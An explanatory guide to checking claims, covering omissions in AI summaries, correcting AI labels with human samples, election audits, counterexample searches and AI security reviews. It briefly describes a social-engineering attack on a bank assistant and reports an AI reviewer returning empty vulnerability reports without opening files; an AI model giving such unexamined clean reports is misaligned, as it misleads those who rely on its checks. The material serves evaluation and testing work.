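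The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code. When Fu and colleagues inserted extra lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested this way scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, so the amount of text did not cause the low scores. They suspect that the models' attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to one another, has nothing to link to where text is missing. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. An evaluator can't use this method on a summary, because placing the markers requires knowing what is missing.

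Newer models have nearly solved part of AbsenceBench. When *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran it with Claude 4 Sonnet, the model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 23% to 45% on code, depending on the prompt. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on contracts, code and worked mathematics problems. The models were still well short of perfect, and their scores on contracts and mathematics dropped further when stray spaces broke up the words, as often happens in scanned documents.

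Stronger models released since then may do better. But AbsenceBench is easier than checking a summary. An ordinary file-comparison program can find every line deleted from the benchmark's documents, while a summary rewords its sources and is supposed to leave most of them out.

### Gaps in the list of facts

A list of facts can also have omissions, and models are bad at noticing those too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models which words in a short list fit a rule, such as containing a double letter. The largest model scored 77% when it judged one word at a time but only 48% when it had to list every word that fit. When models reviewed answer keys, they caught planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After adjusting for false alarms, the gap was smaller, at 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for omissions.

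These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap almost disappeared for sets defined by a simple rule, but no simple rule defines which facts in an accident report are important. Fox and colleagues had better results with their own lists. On invented consultations whose writers had recorded the main facts, the model found 646 of the 650 facts, but each consultation was a single conversation, much shorter than fifty reports. An evaluator who uses a model to list facts should test it on a few passages whose facts a person has already listed by hand.

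*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes another way to check whether a summary includes a given fact, by changing the fact in the source and measuring how much less probable the summary becomes under a language model. The probability should fall further if the summary contains the fact. Across four small models, the method ranked summaries that omitted a fact as more likely to be missing it than summaries that included it 76% to 83% of the time. This fell to between 59% and 62% after a correction for the effect of merely rewording the source. The method also requires someone to choose the facts beforehand.

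### Who decides what mattered

Without a written standard, judging how important a detail is comes down to nearly a matter of taste. When two models graded the same details for Fox and colleagues without one, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.18. Another pair, given a written standard, reached 0.66. The two pairs graded different sets of details, so the standard may not explain the whole difference.

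Models and experts can disagree even when there is a written standard. A doctor on the team reviewed ten missing facts that the system had graded critical, and at first agreed that only one was. After a second look with more context, the doctor agreed about six, and considered all ten clinically relevant. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared AI judges with clinicians on answers from medical chatbots. When both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% their concerns were entirely different. So even if an AI judge agrees with experts about which summaries are incomplete, it may not reliably identify what is missing.

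The threshold for counting a fact as important also has a large effect on the result. When Fox and colleagues' system flagged notes for missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, because good notes routinely leave out minor facts. In the example with sixty passages, a second engineer might accept only 8 of the 12 facts as important, including one of the three that are missing, which would lower the estimated omission rate from 25% to 12.5%.

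A plant manager and an insurer need different facts from the same accident reports, so the people who will use a summary, or someone who knows their decisions well, should set the standard for what it includes. Two people can then grade the list of facts independently, and the evaluator can report the omission rate under each person's grades.

### When the sources conflict

Checking a summary against a list of separate facts may not reveal selective use of sources, such as describing mostly the reports that don't blame poor training. The summary may still contain a few facts from each side, so the evaluator has to compare its balance with that of the sources.

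For each main conclusion, someone who hasn't read the summary should record what all the sources, or a random sample of them, conclude. Suppose 9 of 15 randomly chosen accident reports blame poor training. At 95% confidence, between 32% and 84% of all the reports do. A summary that describes training as rarely blamed is wrong, even if every report it cites blames something else.

A summary can fairly treat sources unequally, because some are better than others. A writer may have good reason to leave out reports by investigators who never visited the site. The evaluator can test that reason by applying it to the reports the summary uses. If several of those also come from investigators who never visited the site, the writer probably chose the reports for their conclusions.

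## Checking a statistic or a generalisation from data

A verified quotation can show that a writer copied a statistic correctly, but not that the statistic is right or means what the writer thinks it means. To check those things, the evaluator has to find out how the figure was produced.

1. Find out what the author counted. The number of errors and the number of notes with at least one error are different figures.
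2. Find the denominator, and any items that the author left out of it.
3. Get the rule that decided whether an item counted.
4. Find out who applied the rule, and whether anyone checked their decisions.
5. Recompute the figure from the underlying records, if they are available.
6. If they aren't, or if they contain judgements such as "error" or "billing", have someone apply the rule to a random sample.

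### What "31% of notes contain an error" means

This figure comes from *One note in three*, a study of AI scribes published in August 2026. Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. A language model searched every note 12 times, proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of those, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

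There were fewer than 618 errors, because several searches often found the same one. One way of grouping the findings gives about 265 distinct errors, and another gives at least 352. Counting notes avoids this problem because each note counts once, however many findings it has.

The mix of notes in the denominator matters more. One product wrote two notes for each consultation, so it supplied half of the notes, and it had the lowest error rate, at 21.3% against 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two. Giving the three products equal weight would raise the overall rate to about 34.7%. The rate also varied with the source of the consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes from recorded British consultations with actors as patients, but in fewer than 19% of the notes from scenarios that the researchers had written. A different mix of products or consultations would have given a different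 total, so the study does not support the claim that "31% of all AI-written notes contain an error".

The products also had no access to patient records, and they often invented names and dates that a record might have supplied. Without those two types of error, the rate is 24.8%.

Recomputing the 31.3% is easy because the study gives both counts. When a source gives only a percentage and a total, the evaluator can at least check that the percentage is possible. No whole number of notes out of 20 makes 31%, for instance. With the full dataset, the evaluator can filter, count and compare rows. The 22 readers in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* relied mainly on charts when they did this to audit an AI tool's conclusions. Recomputing catches arithmetic mistakes and missing rows, but it reproduces the same wrong figure if the rows were mislabelled.

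### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Suppose a report states that 40% of a company's 10,000 complaints concern billing, because a language model labelled 4,000 of them that way. The model makes mistakes, and they don't necessarily cancel out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the raw share is generally biased, however many items the model labels. A model that wrongly labels 12% of non-billing complaints as billing would produce a share of 12% even if no complaint concerned billing.

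To correct the model's figure, people label a random sample of 400 complaints. They find that 35% concern billing, while the model put 41% of the same 400 in that category. The model therefore overcounts by about six points, so they subtract six points from its figure for all the complaints to get the corrected share.

corrected share = model's share of all complaints − (model's share of the sample − people's share of the sample)

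= 40% − (41% − 35%) = 34%

The result is a point below the people's own figure. The model labelled a slightly larger share of the sample as billing than of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many billing complaints. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named the method and extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They note that this version for averages is the *difference estimator*, which survey statisticians already used.

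The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but it needs a random sample that nobody has used to improve the model or its instructions. Replacing the model's labels with the people's on just the 400 complaints would lower the 40% only to about 39.8%, because the model's mistakes would remain in the other 9,600. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that mixing the two types of label in this way can bias the result.

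### The interval, and when the correction gains little

The 95% confidence interval for the corrected share is

34% ± 1.96 × √(D/n + M/N)

Here n is the number of complaints that people labelled, 400, and N is the number that the model labelled, 10,000. M is the variance of the model's labels, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. D is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the person's label on the same complaint. If the claim is only about these 10,000 complaints, not future ones, the M/N term is left out and the interval is slightly narrower.

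D depends on how often the model and the people disagree, which can't be calculated from the three percentages. Suppose people overruled 32 of the model's billing labels and found 8 billing complaints that it had missed. They disagreed with it on 10% of the sample, so D is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the interval is 34% ± 3.2 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 35% ± 4.7 points, and people would have to label about 860 complaints to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

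Now suppose people overruled 92 of the model's billing labels and added 68 that it had missed. The model still labels 41% of the sample as billing and people still label 35%, so the corrected share is still 34%. But the interval is now ± 6.2 points, which is wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight λ. The estimate becomes 35% + λ × (40% − 41%), so λ = 1 applies the full correction and λ = 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best weight is about 0.74 with 40 disagreements and 0.15 with 160.

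| Method | 40 disagreements in 400 | 160 disagreements in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 35.0% ± 4.7 | 35.0% ± 4.7 |
| Full correction | 34.0% ± 3.2 | 34.0% ± 6.2 |
| Weighted correction | 34.3% ± 2.9 | 34.9% ± 4.6 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that if the model's labels explain a share R² of the variation in human labels, they reduce the number of human labels needed by about that share. R² is 0.63 with 40 disagreements and 0.02 with 160. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the benefit is often small or negligible in practice.

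*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 4,501 ratings by American workers with those of 33 AI judges, each a different combination of model and method. The workers' ratings came from an existing survey, in which they scored AI-written responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

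Most of these judges would have passed a common test, which checks whether a judge ranks two responses in the same order as a person does. All 33 did better than chance, and 25 got at least 60% of the pairs right. But a judge that rates five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 puts them in the same order as a worker who rates them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and would accept none of them where the worker accepts three. Matching the average isn't enough either. One judge's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of the responses. An evaluator who wants to use a judge to estimate a share should test how well it estimates that share.

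Lyu and Thompson then recalibrated some judges' scores with worker ratings and applied the correction. This removed almost all the bias, but the intervals were wider than those from the worker ratings alone at every sample size they tried. Weighting the original scores instead made the estimates slightly more precise at best. Even after recalibration, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so it could reduce the estimate's standard deviation by at most about 4.3%. Giving weak judges full weight made the standard deviation up to 1.8 times as large as with the worker ratings alone.

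Newer models may do better, but the models may not be the main problem. Only one worker rated each response, so Lyu and Thompson could not tell how much of the disagreement came from differences between workers. If workers differ widely, even a judge that knew the average rating for every response would predict single ratings poorly, and the correction would gain little.

Correcting the total also doesn't correct comparisons within the data. If the model overcounts billing complaints more in long messages than in short ones, and messages have grown longer, its counts will show a rise that didn't happen. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found this kind of distortion when language models labelled online conversations, and measuring agreement with human labels did not reveal it. To check a trend or a difference between groups, an evaluator should therefore have people label a separate sample from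 each period or group.

### Election audits: testing a total by sampling

"Most complaints concern billing" is a looser claim than "34% concern billing", because the evaluator only has to establish that the share is above half. Election officials have the same task when they confirm that the winner reported by a machine count won. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) credits the statistician Philip Stark with developing the first methods that control the risk of confirming a wrong result.

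In a *risk-limiting audit*, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a 10% limit, an audit corrects a wrong outcome at least 90% of the time. This does not mean there is a 10% chance that the final result is wrong, because most reported outcomes may be right.

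Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, give a version that someone can do with pencil and paper. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the valid votes, and the auditors allow one percentage point for small counting errors. They start with a number T = 1. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18, and each valid ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. T is the probability of the ballots drawn so far if the winner had 59%, divided by their probability if the vote were tied. The auditors stop and confirm the result when T passes 9.9, which would happen after fourteen ballots if all of them were for the winner. If T falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots by hand.

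A narrow margin needs a larger sample because each ballot provides less evidence. With a reported share of 52%, a ballot for the winner multiplies T by only 1.02, and nearly as many ballots lower T as raise it. The expected sample is 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. The number of votes cast hardly affects the sample size. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, with a reported 61.1% of the vote, by examining about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots.

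If the machine recorded how it read each ballot, auditors can compare its reading with their own, which takes far fewer ballots. Let m be the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. For the outcome to be wrong, the machine must have given the winner a rival's vote on at least m/2 of the ballots, or made a larger number of smaller errors. The zero-miss bound implies that about 4.6/m ballots without a discrepancy rule this out at 90% confidence. Lindeman and Stark's rule is slightly stricter, at 4.8/m. The table assumes two candidates and no invalid ballots.

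| Winner's reported share | Lead | Ballots expected without machine readings | Ballots needed with readings, if all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10 points | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4 points | 3,860 | 120 |

The same arithmetic works for complaints. If a model labelled 55% of them as billing, a person who checked 48 at random and agreed with every label could confirm that most were about billing, at a 10% risk limit. But with a majority that small, each complaint in the sample that the model had wrongly labelled as billing would add 70 to the required sample size, so the comparison suits only models that are rarely wrong. Otherwise the evaluator should ignore the model's labels and count the billing complaints in a larger sample, as in the first type of audit.

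The 2011 audit of two contests in the city of Merced, California, shows how auditors can prevent tampering. The county's machines couldn't report how they had read individual ballots, so a PhD student wrote software that read images of all 7,120. The readings went online before the sample was drawn, so anyone could check that they did not change afterwards. Four people each contributed two digits to the number that started the random draw. The auditors examined 198 ballots by hand, and all matched the software's readings. An evaluator checking AI labels can likewise have the labels published before drawing the sample.

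None of this helps if the ballots are unreliable. Lindeman and Stark write that an audit might be "mere theater" without good evidence that no ballots have been altered, added or lost. A sample from a complaints database has the same weakness if someone has deleted complaints from it.

Election auditors can look at the evidence after every ballot and stop when it is strong enough, because their test allows for this. The interval for the complaints does not, so someone who keeps labelling until it looks narrow enough, or until it excludes 50%, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine AI and human labels so that the interval stays valid whenever labelling stops. They also send people more of the items whose human label is hard to predict, and weight the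 results to correct for this. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, against about 1,100 for the best rival method. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, apply a similar idea to company accounts, using AI predictions of which transactions are misstated to help choose what to check.

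### How the rule changes the rate

Before an election audit starts, officials decide how to interpret ambiguous ballots. Few statistics come with such precise rules for what to count, and a larger sample doesn't settle disagreements about what counts, such as those between lawyers over which documents are relevant. Fox and colleagues measured how much these rules matter by reviewing part of their material again.

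They took 115 of the 565 notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. The original instruction was to refute a candidate if the models could defensibly do so. The new one was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
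|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, strict, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction turned 902 of Claude's rejections into verified errors and reversed none of its acceptances. So "28% of notes contain an error" and "97% of notes contain an error" are both accurate reports about the same notes. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude. Adding a second model and a tiebreak barely changed the total, so a panel of reviewers does not guarantee that a rate is right.

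Fox and colleagues write that neither figure is the true rate. Clinicians' judgements suggest that the strict figure is too low. A doctor on the team and an outside clinician each reviewed a separate sample without knowing which findings the panel had verified. The doctor upheld 20 of 21 verified findings and the outside clinician upheld 12 of 12, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. This is weak evidence, partly because the 13 came from candidates that the panel had rated important. The clinicians also accepted almost everything they saw, so they may have tended to agree with any reported error.

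The strict rule also changed which types of error seemed common. The panel verified 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those about invented content, but only 6.1% of the omissions. A reviewer can settle whether a dose is wrong by looking at the transcript, but an omission requires judging what the note should have contained, so a reviewer looking for reasons to refute it can easily find them. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

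As a result, omissions made up only 23.1% of the verified errors, far below the 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. Omissions would have been the largest group if the panel had verified them as often as invented content. The lower share does not show that these scribes leave out less. The one earlier study that counted the share of notes with an omission found 18%, and the census found 15.4%.

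Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem, because it moves the AI's figure towards the one the human labellers' rule would give. The evaluator should therefore write the rule down and test it on some borderline cases before the labelling starts. If two reasonable rules give very different rates, reporting both is better. Two published rates are comparable only if they use the same rule and the same denominator. If nobody looked for a type of error, its rate is unknown and shouldn't be treated as zero. The claim about the scribes would then read as follows.

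> Three AI scribes wrote 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations, without access to patient records. AI reviewers were told to reject any finding they could defensibly refute, and they confirmed at least one error in 177 of the notes (31.3%). In a sample of 115 notes, a more lenient instruction raised the share with a confirmed error from 27.8% to 96.5%.

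## Testing a general claim by looking for counterexamples

A random sample cannot show that every branch files its accounts on time, and many important claims are also about every case. The claim "This assistant never reveals a customer's balance" covers every question anyone could ask the assistant, so nobody can list all the cases to check. An evaluator can only look for a counterexample and, if nobody finds one, work out what that means.

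### What surviving a test is worth

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper concluded that scientists should try to refute their theories and keep, for now, the ones that survive. He denied that surviving makes a theory probably true.

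Someone deciding whether to rely on a claim also needs to know whether it has survived hard tests or only easy ones. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test *severe* if it would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. When the test is a search for a counterexample, that probability is the search's sensitivity. The arithmetic for a missing treaty therefore applies here too, and a failed search with sensitivity s multiplies the odds that a counterexample exists by 1 − s. Mayo, like Popper, objects to putting a probability on the claim itself. An evaluator who agrees can simply report how severe the test was.

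A search for counterexamples is severe if the searcher is able to find them, wants to find them and looks where the claim is most likely to fail. Suppose an auditor tests the claim that every branch files on time. Checking the 20 branches that lost their accountant during the year is a good test, while checking 20 that head office recommends is hardly a test. The first sample is useful for this purpose even though it would badly overestimate how often branches in general file late.

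### Running the search

1. Write down what would count as a counterexample, and who decides borderline cases.
2. Give the search to someone who gains by finding one and had no part in writing the claim.
3. List the places where the claim is most likely to fail, and search them with methods that differ from one another.
4. Log every attempt and the time it took, including the attempts that led nowhere.
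5. Fix in advance how long the search will last if nothing turns up.
6. Verify any counterexample before rejecting the claim.

A checker has to define the terms of a general claim before looking for counterexamples, because people defend such claims by narrowing them. If a company claims that its branches are never late and a checker finds one that was, head office may answer that delays caused by floods don't count. Popper objected to rescuing a theory by changing what its words mean after the evidence is in. A company may reasonably narrow its claim, but the new claim needs its own test.

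A search for counterexamples can stop at the first verified one, since one is enough to refute a general claim. It should not stop early just because nothing has turned up, since a short search can fail to find a counterexample to almost any claim. For that reason, someone who hopes the claim is true should not set the time limit.

The search log matters most when the search finds no counterexample, because "nobody has found a counterexample" may mean that ten specialists spent a month looking or that nobody looked.

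### Random tests and chosen inputs

A bank wants to know whether its AI assistant ever reveals one customer's balance to another. The evaluator asks the assistant 3,000 questions drawn at random from last month's records and reads the answers. None of the answers reveals another customer's balance, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that this happens on at most 0.1% of such questions.

That is useful evidence about ordinary customers, but even there it leaves room for trouble. Suppose customers ask 200,000 questions a day.

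| Share of ordinary questions that cause a leak | Chance that 3,000 random tests include one | Leaks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | one every five days |

The test doesn't show what a thief could do, because a thief doesn't choose questions at random. The thief might pose as an auditor who needs a sample record in a particular format. If that works once, it will probably work again, and the thief can repeat it for every account. Customers may not have sent any such message last month, in which case even testing every question from that month would have missed it.

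So the evaluator has to settle which claim the bank is making. Random cases can support "Fewer than one ordinary question in 1,000 causes a leak", because that is a claim about an average. "The assistant never leaks" is about the worst case, so it has to be tested with rare or deliberately chosen inputs. A successful attack would refute it without showing that ordinary customers are at risk.

Now suppose that skilled testers try 200 attacks and all of them fail. The zero-miss bound doesn't apply, because the attacks are not a random sample. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the testers are, which the bank can measure by giving them copies of the assistant with planted weaknesses. If they find 8 of 10, their sensitivity is about 80%, though with so few it could be as low as 49%. If there was a 50% chance of a real weakness before the search, a failed search lowers it to 17%,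 or to about a third if their sensitivity is 49%. Both figures assume that real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones.

### The 3SUM hypothesis

The *3SUM hypothesis* in computer science is a recent example of a claim that proved false after capable, motivated people had spent decades searching for a counterexample. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers. According to the hypothesis, no algorithm is *truly subquadratic*, meaning that none takes time n^(2 − ε) or less for some fixed ε above zero.

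The evidence for the 3SUM conjecture looked strong. Decades of work had produced only speed-ups too small to change the exponent in the running time. Researchers had proved that a faster algorithm for any of a long list of other problems would yield a faster one for 3SUM, so everyone who had failed to speed up those problems had in effect failed on 3SUM as well. As late as February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, called the conjectured limit a "long-standing barrier".

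Eight months later, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published an algorithm that takes time n^1.9992. Vassilevska Williams had also worked on the February paper. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm while working on an Anthropic employee's request to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The session took 16 million tokens and had no human input.

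Fast matrix multiplication computes every entry of a product, while the problems linked to 3SUM need only a few scattered entries, so it seemed the wrong tool. The new algorithm takes a method that Coppersmith published more than forty years earlier, in 1982, and leaves out the operations that only serve unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried the same idea with other matrix identities and failed, so able people had already searched very close to the solution. If most of the others believed that matrix multiplication could not help, their many failures were less independent than they seemed.

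There was even a proof supporting the hypothesis, which showed that algorithms need n² steps if they learn about the numbers only by comparing combinations of at most three of them with zero. The new algorithm does other things with the numbers, so the proof did not cover it. Like an index of a conference's main track, the proof was complete for a narrower scope than the claim's.

Timing programs could not have revealed the speedup, because even if constant factors are ignored, n^1.9992 is half of n² only when the list has about 10^376 numbers. The counterexample is also a general claim, that the algorithm is correct and fast enough on every list, which test runs can't establish, so it needed a proof. Anthropic had an internal model check the main results, including the one for 3SUM, in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

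Alman and Vassilevska Williams discuss possible replacements for the hypothesis, including one about the related problem of finding triangles in networks. Their method speeds up this problem when one part of the network is much smaller than the others, but not when the parts are balanced. The balanced version may be hard, but largely the same people had failed to speed up both versions, so their failure on the balanced one should now count as weaker evidence that it is.

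### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A *polytope* is a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions. Its *diameter* is the most edges you might have to follow to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. A cube has three dimensions and six flat sides, or *facets*, and its diameter is 3. Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of facets and d the number of dimensions. A single polytope with a larger diameter is enough to show that it isn't, and Francisco Santos built one in 2010, with a diameter of 1.05 × (n − d).

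The *polynomial Hirsch conjecture* is much weaker, stating only that some polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter of every polytope. No single polytope can refute it, because some larger polynomial always accommodates that polytope. A refutation requires a family of polytopes whose diameters eventually outgrow every polynomial. Without first writing down what counts as a counterexample, a researcher could spend years collecting individual polytopes that can't refute the conjecture.

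On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a construction of such a family. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls organising a collaborative project in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. The project did neither, and specialists drew modest conclusions from that. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some expected the conjecture to be true, others false, and most would not have bet either way.

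Random tests would never have refuted the conjecture. Huiberts reports that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a 1 followed by ten quintillion zeros. Nobody can write down such a polytope or trace paths along its edges, so here too the counterexample rests on a proof, which Lean has checked.

The conjecture mattered because the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under many constraints, moves along the edges of a polytope. Real software departs from the textbook version, for example by shifting the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and co-workers had already proved that the method runs in polynomial time with such shifts. Someone who needs the simplex method to work can rely on that result, even though the general claim about polytopes is false.

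### How often counterexamples settle open problems

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in the collection OpenAI released in October were counterexamples, and that most of the others were general proofs. The collection therefore doesn't support the impression these two cases might give, that AI systems are mainly good at finding counterexamples.

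The one-fifth figure doesn't measure the chance that a long-standing conjecture is false, because the count covers only problems on which the system got a result, and because a general proof can also refute a conjecture.

The October collection also gives a rough idea of how strongly a failed search by such a system suggests that a conjecture is true. The 372 results came from about 4,000 open problems, or 9%, with the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing for each. If the system would likewise refute one false conjecture in ten, then a failed attempt on a conjecture with a 50% chance of being false would lower that chance only to 47%. A failed search would be stronger evidence if it were longer or used a stronger model. OpenAI published summaries of the system's attempts for only ten of the results, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the other attempts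 were.

How strongly a failed search for counterexamples supports a claim changes as searchers improve. A report that nobody has found a counterexample should list who searched, when and with what tools, and someone should repeat the search when a much stronger searcher becomes available.

### Proving that no counterexample exists

When nobody can check every case, only a proof can fully confirm an "always" claim. The *exponent of matrix multiplication* is the smallest power of n that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows when n is large. The school method gives an exponent of 3. By 2024 the best known method gave about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

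In October 2026, OpenAI announced a matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. One working method is enough to prove that this exponent can be reached, and others soon confirmed OpenAI's. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version. The claim that no method does better was still unproven. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that three researchers soon showed that the type of argument behind the new method could not go below 9/4, but another type of argument still might have.

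OpenAI's proof of 24 November rules out every method with an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, including methods nobody has thought of yet. It starts by supposing that such a method exists. The method would make it possible to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether the items in a list are all different. Enough compression would bring the resources these networks need below a minimum set by a separate result, so the method cannot exist. No record of failed attempts could have established this. The proof also refuted the expectation that the exponent is 2 without producing a counterexample of the usual kind.

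The proof also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, while the school method uses a billion multiplications. Much better methods may still exist for matrices of practical size.

An evaluator still has to compare the claim with the exact statement proved. According to Maier, the version that Lean checks covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, and requires the output to be exactly right for all matrices. The written proof also allows division. Neither proof rules out a faster method that gives approximate answers or works only for matrices of a special kind, so "no faster method exists" is true only for methods that meet the proofs' conditions.

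## Judging a report that code has no bugs or vulnerabilities

"This code has no vulnerabilities" is a claim about every input that anyone could give a program. A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker can use, for example to read other people's data. Before releasing a program, a company usually asks a human auditor or an AI system to look for vulnerabilities. If the reviewer finds none, the company gets a *no-finding report*. As with any failed search, the report is good evidence only to the extent that the reviewer would have found a vulnerability if there were one.

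### What the report should contain

An empty report can follow two weeks of careful work or almost none. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three AI models on 40 past changes to Airbnb's code, each of which had introduced a confirmed vulnerability. In 12 of the 40 reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 returned an empty list of findings without opening any files. It had looked only at the change itself, often one line, and judged it harmless. Missing permission checks most often enter code through small changes like these.

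Someone who sees only the empty list can't tell such a review from a thorough one. The reviewer should therefore also record:

1. the exact version of the code;
2. the files it opened, and the ones it didn't;
3. the classes of flaw it looked for, and the rule for what counts as one;
4. the tools it ran, and any tool results it relied on;
5. the model or person, the time spent and the number of attempts;
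6. how sure it had to be before reporting a finding.

The third item can change the answer. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 add-on packages for AI agents in a public registry and found 1,555 that depended on a third-party component with a publicly known vulnerability. Input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of them. An auditor who counts any vulnerable component and one who counts only reachable ones would therefore disagree about more than 1,500 packages.

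The last item matters because many reviewers are told to keep quiet when in doubt. Airbnb instructed models to leave out any finding below 70% confidence and, when reviewing single changes, to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. When a model missed the known flaw in a change, its report was empty 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The rule is sensible because developers ignore tools that raise too many false alarms, but it makes an empty report weaker evidence that the code has no flaws. An invented report that avoids these problems might read as follows.

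> On 3 December 2026 we reviewed version 4.1.7 of the payments service for missing permission checks, injection flaws and unsafe file handling. Our AI reviewer opened 212 of the 340 source files (list attached) and none of the third-party components. We ran it five times, for six hours in total. It reported no flaws, but it withheld nine findings that it rated below 70%. An engineer read and rejected all nine. The same setup found 21 of 40 past flaws in this service. We did not look for ways to overload the service.

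### Testing the reviewer on known flaws

The sentence about past flaws is the most useful for judging how much a report of no flaws means, because it gives the reviewer's recall. A team can measure recall with planted flaws or, as Airbnb did, with real ones. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri collected vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers had reported. A confirmed flaw must be in the code just before its fix and gone just after, so the date of the fix identifies a version that certainly contains the flaw. The models either reviewed the change that had introduced a flaw or searched the code as it stood before the fix, without being told whether there was anything to find. GPT-5.5 then compared their findings with the original description of the flaw.

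| Model | Flaws found when reviewing the change (40), with 95% interval | Flaws found when searching the code (49), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5% to 67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2% to 73.6%) |
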